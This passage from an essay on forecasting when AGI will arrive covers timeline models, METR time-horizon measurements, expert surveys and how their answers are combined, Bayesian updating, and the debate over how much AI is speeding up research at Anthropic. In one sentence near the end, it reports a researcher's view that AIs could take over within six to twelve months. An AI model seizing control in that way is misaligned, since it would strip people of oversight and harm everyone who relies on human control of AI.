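The modellers acknowledge that data supports only some of the model's inputs and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They assume that progress on training data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, which probably makes the forecasts too early. They also leave out AI's effect on chip design and manufacturing, which probably makes the forecasts too late. The long tail comes from simulations that run into the 2050s and beyond, where the modellers trust the model least. They warn that the further they extrapolate, the more likely reality is to diverge dramatically from the model.

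Time horizons have defects of their own. The experts who timed the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who timed the shorter ones. Because of the way METR fits its curve, an AI can get better at some tasks but end up with a shorter horizon. Long tasks are also expensive to create and time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less.

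Time horizons also depend heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer on programming tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. For ordinary work inside AI companies, they may be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google reported for internal work, and found that the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times too long at 80 percent reliability. A 33-fold error is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling it would delay a forecast by only 20 months if the gap stayed the same size. Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

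METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) keeps the same basic structure and makes deliberately cautious assumptions. It gives a similar result over a longer period, with a median of late 2032 for 99 percent automation of AI research.

The model's biggest known error was predicting progress that was too slow. In November 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic implied that AI was already progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version had given that less than a 4 percent chance in August. In response, Lifland and colleagues discarded every run that didn't match the new figure and recalculated the distribution from the rest. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining runs was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the median moved later, because progress in the runs that met both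 conditions had accelerated more gradually. This is a sensible way to learn from evidence, but it relies on the runs that were least likely under the model.

### Will bottlenecks lower the hazard after 2030?

The AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow as companies run into limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect the same in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, leaving aside any work AI does on its own development. If progress depends on these inputs, AGI is more likely to arrive while they are growing fast, so the hazard should fall once their growth slows.

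In December 2025, the AI Futures Project calculated that leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, about as much as the world economy produces, by the end of 2031. Either AI will be doing most of the world's work by then, or revenue growth will have slowed. Slower revenue growth would make it hard to keep multiplying spending on chips and researchers.

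Davidson's 2021 forecast already had this shape. He assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11 percent a year until 2036 and 4 percent a year after that, and that spending on computing power would level off. His figures imply an average annual hazard of about 0.5 percent up to 2036 and 0.2 percent for the rest of the century.

To see how much a slowdown matters, suppose that each tenfold increase in effective compute has a fixed chance of producing AGI if nobody has built it yet. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which Davidson co-wrote, says that effective compute for training has recently risen about tenfold a year. The table compares two forecasters and assumes that this growth either continues or slows after 2030 to tenfold every five years.

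| Chance of AGI per tenfold increase | Growth after 2030 | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Continues | 59% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Early 2030 |
| 20% | Slows | 59% | 74% | 89% | Early 2030 |
| 5% | Continues | 19% | 51% | 83% | Mid-2040 |
| 5% | Slows | 19% | 26% | 40% | 2078 |

The slowdown doesn't affect the first forecaster's median, because she expects AGI before it starts, but it moves her 99 percent date from 2047 to 2114. It delays the second forecaster's median by 38 years. In the AI Futures Model, whose central estimates are early, slower growth in computing power and staff accounted for only about one year of the delay in forecasts from the group's previous model to the December version.

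Bottlenecks are a reason to expect the hazard to fall, but they don't determine how high it is before it falls. The second forecaster accepts the whole bottleneck argument, which people sometimes sum up as "AGI by 2030 or not for a long time", and still gives AGI only a 19 percent chance by 2030.

The argument fails if AI can replace the missing researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that this has begun. As Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.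 However, the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the finding about bottlenecks only extends to late 2027.

How long AI researchers could keep progress going without many more chips depends on how fast good ideas become harder to find. Forethought's estimate uses a number $r$, and progress speeds up by itself if $r$ is above 1. Forethought puts $r$ between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. The AI Futures Project's December estimates were less favourable to such a speed-up. Considering only AI's growing skill at choosing experiments, the Project found that each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last in the median case, but doublings would get faster in 38 percent of runs. If they get faster, the hazard could rise steeply just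 when chips and staff run short. Forethought thinks software could improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI takes over AI research, equal to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

The argument also assumes that the chance of AGI in a given year depends on how fast the inputs grow, as it does when a trial is a 1 percent increase in computing power. If a trial is a calendar year, a slowdown doesn't change that chance. The truth may lie between these two cases. If AGI requires a single new idea, for example, an industry that stopped growing in 2032 would still have far more researchers and chips than today's, and could test far more ideas each year. The hazard might then stay level for decades.

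Even if bottlenecks lower the hazard, 2030 is only a rough date for them. By August, Halstead expected more spending on AI infrastructure than he had in December, which could postpone the slowdown. Kokotajlo thought a slowdown might come much sooner. Companies had rapidly increased the computing power they used for reinforcement learning since 2024, and he expected the pace to drop once this made up most of their training. *METR Time Horizons* likewise predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027. METR found the opposite in autumn 2026, at least at Anthropic. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed his March 2025 prediction that four sources of progress, including reinforcement learning, would keep working through 2028. They have so far, and he underestimated the gains they would bring by the end of 2026.

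## How surveys draw distributions out of experts

Few AI researchers have run a forecasting model, and they spend about 15 minutes on a survey, so survey organizers ask each researcher for a few points on a probability distribution and fill in the rest themselves.

### Three answers and a curve

Grace and colleagues ran the best-known surveys of this kind in 2016, 2022 and October 2023. For the 2023 survey, they wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered each a $50 reward, and 15 percent responded.

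Each respondent asked when a milestone would be reached gave three pairs of a year and a probability. A random half received the probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half received periods and estimated the probability of reaching the milestone within each one. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or machines that beat people at every task, the periods were 10, 20 and 40 years.

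Three points don't make a distribution, so the researchers fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers. Gamma curves start at zero and have a long right tail. The density $t$ years from now is proportional to

$$t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta},$$

where $k$ sets the shape and $\theta$ (theta) stretches the curve along the time axis. A computer looks for the values that bring the curve closest to the three stated probabilities. Take someone who gives HLMI a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 20 and 90 percent within 50, which were the median answers of the people who had to name years. With $k = 1.5$ and $\theta$ about 17, the curve gives 10, 50 and 88 percent for those periods, which is close enough.

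Some fits are much worse, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't pass through every set of three points. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the data for AI Impacts, gives the example of a respondent who put a 90 percent chance on reaching a milestone within 150 years. The fitted curve put the chance at 99.98 percent, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in several thousand. When he tried more flexible curves that match all three answers exactly, the combined result hardly changed.

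The last step is to average the individual curves date by date:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t).$$

If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 10, 30 and 80 percent, the combined curve is at 40 percent for that year, the average of the three. Statisticians call the combined distribution a mixture. It includes both each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between them.

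Before any of this, Grace and colleagues cleaned the raw answers. Some people typed "never" or "infinity", which the researchers replaced with 100 million years. Another 196 people, about 7 percent of all respondents, at least once gave a later date a lower probability than an earlier one, which is incoherent, so the researchers removed those answers.

The table shows the dates at which the mixtures reach 10 and 50 percent.

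| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations automatable, 10% | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| All occupations automatable, 50% | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 2023 HLMI figures combine the answers of 1,714 people. The combined 50 percent date was 13 years earlier than in the summer 2022 survey. Over the six years before that survey, the date had moved by only one year. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

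These figures show what experts thought in 2023. Grace and colleagues published the journal version in October 2025, and the survey's 10 percent date falls soon after the end of 2026. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), an article about the survey's methods, mentions a further round in 2024 with results "coming soon", but as of May 2026 the AI Impacts blog had no post announcing them.

Grace gives two reasons to doubt that mainly enthusiasts replied: the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of the people who answered any question finished the survey. The researchers also looked up details of people who hadn't replied and found that people with a first degree from Asia were somewhat less likely to respond. Respondents from that group expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others did, so a perfectly representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier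 date. This error is much smaller than the effect of how the question was worded.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The published date of 2047 for a 50 percent chance of HLMI combines both halves of the sample. The mixture would have reached 50 percent after 17 years, in 2040, with only the half that named years, and after 34 years, in 2057, with only the half that named probabilities.

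Adamczewski's tables of raw answers show the same effect without any curve-fitting. These are the median responses.

| Milestone | People who named years | People who named probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| All occupations automatable | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

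One group's median answers imply a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 20 years, and the other's imply 30 percent. The gap is larger for some more specific questions. On automating the work of shop assistants, AI Impacts found that the median respondent who had to supply a probability gave 50 percent by 2043. Among those who had to supply a year, about 85 percent said the chance would reach 50 percent by 2043 or earlier.

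The survey assigned people to the two groups at random, and each group had hundreds of members, so the difference can't come from one group being more optimistic by nature. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted herself, but many would presumably have given quite different dates if they had received the other version. Many AI researchers seem to be like the earlier forecaster who would buy a ticket on AGI at $45 but sell only at $65, except that their gap is much wider. Adamczewski says a purist might call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable" rather than say that the experts disagree.

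Nobody knows which version gives better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues weight them equally. The usual way to choose would be to compare their past accuracy, but, as Sarma and colleagues note, experts have no track record on AGI.

The surveys are more reliable as a measure of change. The 17-year gap between the two versions of the question is larger than the 13-year fall in the combined date, but both surveys used both versions, so the wording can't explain the fall. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

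### Every task and every occupation

A separate group of 774 respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their mixture reached 50 percent in 2116, 69 years after the one for HLMI. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. In all three surveys, however, the estimated date for occupations was more than sixty years later than the date for tasks.

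Grace and colleagues say they don't know why, but offer several possible explanations. One is that respondents were told to assume undisrupted science only for the HLMI question. The occupations question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, so respondents had just been thinking about hard cases. They may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks". Or they may have estimated when employers would actually use the machines, although they were told to consider only feasibility.

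Disruption can't explain much of the gap by itself. The HLMI mixture reaches just over 50 percent by 2051, while Adamczewski's reconstruction of the occupations mixture reaches 20 percent. If the two groups differed only in whether they allowed for disruption, the occupations group would have to see at least a 60 percent chance of a catastrophe that would delay automation past 2051, and few people think the chance is that high.

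The idea that people were thinking of physical work also looks doubtful. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automatable, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of science, healthcare, management and the arts, so AI researchers apparently think their own jobs are unusually safe. It seems more likely that thinking about particular jobs made full automation feel further away, because people can list tasks without picturing a particular worker, such as a surgeon, doing them. Researchers could test this by asking some people the final question without the earlier ones.

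The researchers also estimated the date a third way. They asked how far each respondent's own area of AI had come towards human level since the respondent began working in it, and assumed progress would continue at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years. The same survey therefore gives 19, 24 or 93 years until something like human-level AI, depending on the question.

When publications that cite the survey give a date, it is usually only the one for HLMI. AI Impacts checked twenty such publications and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later date for full automation. Adamczewski thinks readers will remember a single result whatever the researchers do, so he pools the two questions with equal weight. The pooled curve reaches 20 percent in 2048, 50 percent in 2073 and 80 percent in 2103. He also reports how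 widely opinions vary, with the middle half of respondents giving probabilities from 1 to 60 percent for 2048.

Pooling stops people from choosing the date they like, but it averages two answers that can't both be right, and few respondents would recognise the result, 2073, as their own forecast. Showing 2047 and 2116 side by side is a better guide to what AI researchers believed in 2023, because the gap shows how little thought respondents had given to either date.

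### Averaging dates or averaging probabilities

A survey can also combine people's dates directly, as Müller and Bostrom did in 2012 and 2013. As we saw, a few very late answers pulled their mean 50 percent date far beyond the median. The mean was also later than the median for the other two probabilities, and the gap widened as the dates got later.

| Probability | Median of the dates | Mean of the dates | Gap |
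|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 14 years |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 41 years |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 108 years |

The mean answer in the 2023 survey is useless because the researchers coded "never" as 100 million years. People who were asked when there would be a 50 percent chance of full automation gave a median answer of 70 years and a mean of about 784,000 years. Fewer than one "never" per hundred answers was enough to produce that mean.

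Averaging probabilities avoids this problem. Someone who says "never" adds zero to the average at every date, and no single person among 1,714 can raise or lower it by more than about 0.06 percentage points. The weakness of this method is that the average barely changes when a small probability is replaced by a tiny one. If one person says 10 percent and another says 1 percent, the mean is 5.5 percent. If the second person says 0.1 percent instead, a tenth as much, the mean only falls to 5.05 percent.

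Another option is to take the median of the respondents' probabilities at each date. AI Impacts prefers this, though with very low confidence, partly because it gives the same curve as taking the median date at each probability. The median curve starts below the mixture and later overtakes it, so it looks more confident than the mixture. It describes a typical respondent and leaves out most of the disagreement among respondents.

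Sometimes there is no typical respondent. Adamczewski found that for full automation by 2080 or 2100, many people's curves were close to 0 percent and many others' were close to 100 percent. The mixture passes 50 percent soon afterwards, at a date that matches neither group's view. It is also very flat there. In his reconstruction, it climbs from 20 to 50 percent in about 60 years, then takes more than 700 years to reach 80. On such a flat curve, a small rise in people's probabilities makes the 50 percent date much earlier. The date for full automation fell by 48 years between 2022 and 2023, compared with 13 years for HLMI, but this doesn't show that people had changed their minds more about occupations than about tasks.

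Survey results also depend on who responds. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. At those conferences, 65 percent of the people invited to take part responded, compared with 10 percent of the members of a Greek AI association. The conference-goers, the group most committed to building AGI, had a median of 2040, the same as the overall median. The other three groups' medians were between 2048 and 2050.

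### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked an expert panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

The table shows the experts' median forecast of the date if the panel does agree, and the overall probabilities after multiplying by 0.8.

| By | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
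|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 percent. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 gives 2057, and a lognormal curve through the same two points gives 2056. Quoting the panel's median as 2050 makes the forecast about seven years too early.

The survey also included superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. They too gave 80 percent, with a conditional median of 2047, which matches the HLMI date from 2023 only by coincidence. If their dates are spread out like the experts', their overall median is around 2054.

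These conversions are approximate because they multiply one group median by another. Suppose a panel has three members. The first gives a 95 percent chance of agreement before 2100 and, if agreement happens, a 10 percent chance that it comes by 2050. The second gives 80 and 50 percent, and the third gives 50 and 70 percent. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to a 40 percent chance of agreement by 2050. But the members' own probabilities of agreement by 2050 are 9.5, 40 and 35 percent, with a median of 35 percent. The Institute could avoid this problem by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median. Members who give less than a 50 percent chance of agreement before 2100 would then have no median date this century.

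The result is still surprising because HLMI requires machines that can also do all physical work, yet the AI researchers of 2023 expected it about ten years sooner than the panel now expects AI that can do office work. The two forecasts differ in many ways. The panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI scientists, its definition of AGI requires the system to be on sale, and its members were not told to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The two groups' answers were also combined differently. But the panel's members had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress and, unlike the researchers, had to forecast their colleagues' opinions.

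### Predicting what the panel will say

A forecast can only be scored once somebody decides whether the event has happened. Asking about the panel's verdict lets the Institute score its forecasts, because a majority vote will settle whether AGI has arrived even if no test can. The drawback is that members may answer with something other than their own probability of AGI.

Let $A$ mean that AGI exists by some date, by a member's own reading of the definition, and let $V$ mean that most of the panel agrees by then that it does. Her answer should be

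$$P(V) = P(V \mid A)\,P(A) + P(V \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

Suppose she gives AGI a 60 percent chance by 2050. She thinks the panel has a 75 percent chance of having recognised it by then if it exists, and a 10 percent chance of having been fooled if it doesn't. She should then report 0.75 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 49 percent. Readers who see only the 49 can't calculate the 60. Her 50 percent date for AGI comes before 2050, but the one she gives the Institute comes after it.

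Experts may also underestimate how much they disagree with one another about dates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Only 10 percent said "a lot", and 44 percent said "not much", although the forecasts were very far apart. Experts who underestimate this disagreement may also misjudge how generously other people will interpret a definition.

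An earlier question to the panel caused more serious confusion. In 2025 the Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked members what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the closest match to what happened. *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, reported the average answer for the rapid scenario as a "23% chance" that it would happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critique from November 2025, objected that the answers weren't probabilities of the scenarios.

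The critique is right. One panelist might think there is a 23 percent chance that AI progresses so fast that everyone picks the rapid scenario, and a 77 percent chance that nobody does. Another might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 23 percent of the panel to exaggerate it and pick the rapid scenario. Both would answer 23 percent, yet the second gives the rapid scenario no chance. The Institute accepted the point and changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to choose that scenario.

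The 2026 question about AGI doesn't have this flaw, because it asks for the probability of a definite event, a majority vote. But the result still depends on who votes. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament answered a similar question with a single judge, estimating the chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed, and they could read his books to get a sense of his standards. By 2057, many of the panel members who answered the 2026 question will have retired, so the panel was partly forecasting the standards of successors who haven't been chosen yet.

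## How distributions change and how they can be tested

A forecaster's timeline can change because time passes without AGI, or because she learns something new about how close it is. A forecast date can move by years without anyone changing their mind, but news reports often treat any later date as a loss of confidence.

### When another year passes without AGI

Once a date $s$ has passed without AGI, the forecaster has to drop all the probability she gave to earlier dates and scale up the rest until it adds up to 1 again:

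$$F(t \mid \text{no AGI by } s) = \frac{F(t) - F(s)}{1 - F(s)}.$$

Her new median is the date when her old curve reaches the point halfway between $F(s)$ and 1. So if the end of 2030 passes without AGI, the short forecaster's median moves to late 2034, her old 75 percent date.

The size of the move depends on how wide the distribution is. The four people below all start with a median at the end of 2030, and AGI has not arrived by then.

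| Shape of the curve | New median | Median wait from the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | Summer 2032 | 1.6 years |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | Late 2034 | 3.9 years |
| Constant hazard | End of 2034 | 4 years |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | End of 2037 | 7 years |

The person in the last row said "four years" in 2026 and, using the same curve, has to say "seven years" in 2030. Similarly, someone who has waited forty minutes for a bus that should come every ten minutes expects a longer wait than when she arrived, because the bus may not be running.

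More distant medians move less. After the same four years, the medium forecaster's median moves from the end of 2039 to early 2042, and the long forecaster's median moves by about six months.

The probability of "never" also rises with each year that passes without AGI. The invented forecaster from earlier, who gives it 6 percent, would have to raise that to 8 percent at the end of 2030 and 13 percent at the end of 2040. Her median would move from spring 2039 to mid-2048, and then to 2067.

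A forecaster whose date stays fixed has therefore become more optimistic about progress. If the forecaster with short timelines still says "end of 2030" at the end of 2028, she must have come to believe that AGI is closer than she had thought.

### What evidence does to a timeline

A forecaster uses Bayes' rule to update on new evidence. She multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by the chance of seeing the evidence if that outcome is true, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose the invented forecaster reads a credible report that AI progress has doubled in speed. The chances in the third column are made up.

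| AGI arrives | Before | Chance of such a report | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 10% | 60% | 6% | 31% |
| 2029–2040 | 45% | 20% | 9% | 46% |
| Later or never | 45% | 10% | 4.5% | 23% |

Her median moves seven years earlier, to spring 2032. Only the ratios in the third column matter. Even a dramatic report would not have changed her distribution if she had thought it equally likely in all three cases.

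Bayes' rule also requires a forecaster's current probability to equal the average of her possible future probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose she gives some event a 40 percent chance and is waiting for a report that is equally likely to be encouraging or discouraging. If an encouraging report would raise her probability to 60 percent, a discouraging one must lower it to 20. If she is already fairly sure that the report will raise her probability, she should make most of that increase now.

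### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project is a good example of how timelines change, because it publishes its revised forecasts and the reasons for them. These are its medians for an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading project's programmers.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
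| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April revision was based partly on measurement and partly on judgement. METR had improved its time-horizon test, and new models had kept to the faster trend, so both men shortened their estimates of how long the horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo cut his from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo, and he lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast for an Automated Coder forward by about six months.

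The AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected automated research sooner than the group did. Its argument follows Bayes' rule. If nobody at these companies expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then, so the fact that some do must be slight evidence that one will.

A much bigger surprise came in November, when METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR staff had spent eleven weeks there, where they held about fifteen interviews and had access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR tracked Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent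 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. This fits METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, since 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7. The speed-up put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and even Kokotajlo's model forecast had given that result less than a 4 percent chance in August.

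How much should a 4 percent surprise count against a model? That depends on what the alternatives predicted. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

$$\text{new odds on the rival} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance the rival gave to what happened}}{\text{chance the model gave to it}}.$$

| Chance the rival gave | Odds multiply by | Rival started at 10% | Rival started at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
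| 4% | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 8% | 2 | 18% | 67% |
| 20% | 5 | 36% | 83% |
| 40% | 10 | 53% | 91% |

A rival model that gave the speed-up a 40 percent chance goes from much less likely than the original model to slightly more likely. But the original doesn't become less likely relative to a rival that gave the speed-up an equally low chance. A rival invented in November to fit November's data should start with a probability well below 10 percent.

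The table assumes that the speed-up is real, but forecasters saw only an estimate of it. Suppose METR would report a figure this high 80 percent of the time if the speed-up were real, and 15 percent of the time if it weren't. The model that gave the speed-up a 4 percent probability should then have given the report 0.04 × 80 + 0.96 × 15 = 17.6 percent. The rival model, which gave the speed-up 40 percent, should have given the report 41 percent. The odds now shift by a factor of 2.3 instead of 10, and a rival that started with a 10 percent probability rises only to 21 percent. The size of the shift therefore depends heavily on the quality of METR's evidence, most of which outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted it.

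In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a SAR in 2027 and a 35 to 65 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028, both assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. METR's report was the biggest reason they moved to these forecasts.

They checked the SAR date with several simpler calculations. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own chart of how much research it has automated gives late 2027, and doing the same with employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. These methods use much the same information from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

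### The dispute over METR's estimate

A doubling of overall progress would require AI to speed up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. (Cotra is employed at METR but did not work on the report.)

AI models improve partly because companies use more computing power to train them. Growth in that computing power hasn't accelerated much, so better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for the experiments that lead to these methods. If labour and experiments matter equally, discovery speeds up only by the square root of the speedup in labour, so labour must be four to nine times as fast. The easy discoveries also run out sooner. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that labour is about ten times as fast, close to the twelvefold gain that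 Anthropic's staff reported informally.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds such numbers implausible. Staff gave them by reacting with emojis to polls on Slack, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models. That figure follows if a team's output grows with the square root of its size. Making everyone seven times faster then raises output as much as having 49 times as many people, so about 2 percent of the researchers with the models would produce as much as all of them without.

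OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same arithmetic, that is a speed-up by a factor of only about 1.3, which would raise the overall pace of progress by 10 to 12 percent. The comparison is a little unfair, because GPT-5.2 already helped with research and OpenAI's results may not apply to Anthropic. Tadepalli accepts that the true gain is probably higher, but not enormously.

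Part of the acceleration could also come from faster growth in computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out as it did for training. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive. Tadepalli estimates that if Anthropic's experiments used twice as much computing power as the old trend would predict, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Multiplying this by the 1.12 from OpenAI's survey gives about 1.4. This is the same figure METR found when it included models from every developer, but it is well short of two.

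The most important objection for AGI timelines doesn't depend on any of these numbers. METR studied the automation of AI research, which many people with long timelines accept is happening. But they think a SAR would still struggle to build an AI that matches experts in law or medicine, because it would lack data from those fields. Tadepalli points out that METR's report has no bearing on this objection.

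A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Leaving aside the chance that TED-AI comes without a SAR,

$$P(\text{TED-AI before 2028}) = P(\text{SAR before 2028}) \times P(\text{TED-AI before 2028} \mid \text{SAR before 2028}).$$

Suppose the report raises two people's probability of a SAR from 30 to 70 percent. If the first thinks TED-AI would follow in time in 70 percent of such cases, her forecast for TED-AI rises from 21 to 49 percent. If the second thinks it would follow in only 10 percent of them, his forecast rises from 3 to 7 percent. Both have learned the same thing about AI research. Tadepalli's argument seems right, but it doesn't show which of them is right about how often TED-AI would follow.

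Mowshowitz thinks the revisions go in the right direction, but he puts the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He also argues, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), that anyone who made a major revision in November should have made it months before. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, and people inside the companies had been saying for some time that progress was very fast.

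Anthropic's August risk report supports this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. A reader who took "not yet" to mean "nowhere near" would have been surprised in November.

The sceptical case from before the report has weakened in one respect. In September, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) gave the lack of visible acceleration as one reason to doubt that AI would soon improve itself at an ever faster pace. Acceleration is now visible, at least at Anthropic. But Naam's main claim is that the feedback from better AI to faster research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and a single doubling in the speed of progress does not require feedback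 that strong.

### How other forecasts have moved

Several well-known people revised their views in November. Mowshowitz reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

Revisions in 2025 went the other way, toward longer timelines. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) says he had seen reasonable arguments that AI would reach an eight-hour time horizon by that August. It didn't, although the horizon was doubling every 135 days, compared with 185 the year before. Progress can speed up and still be evidence against the shortest timelines if it is slower than they imply.

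Large panels' forecasts change more slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters in mid-2025, and again in spring 2026, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the participants changed their rating by no more than a point, and 11 percent lowered theirs by more than a point. The institute hasn't published a comparison from after METR's report.

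The most quoted change is in the Metaculus forecast for a "general" AI system, which went from about 50 years away in 2020 to about 6 in early 2025. The forecast has changed less smoothly since then. The figures for 2020 to February 2026 come from 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

| Forecast made in | Estimated date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Around 2070 | About 50 |
| Early 2025 | 2031 | About 6 |
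| February 2026 | 2033 | About 7 |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | About 4 |
| December 2026 | April 2030 | About 3 |

Over the year to February 2026, the median moved two years later, and so did the date by which forecasters saw a 25 percent chance. Much of this shift may reflect a year passing without AGI rather than growing doubt. A lognormal curve through the early-2025 dates puts enough probability on its first year that ruling out that year moves the median one to two years later, even if nothing else in the forecast changes. The move to earlier dates after February can't be explained this way, because waiting can only push the date later. Forecasters either saw new evidence or changed their minds about the old evidence. Some of the movement may also come from people joining and leaving the crowd, rather than from anyone changing their mind.

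### Why one arrival date settles so little

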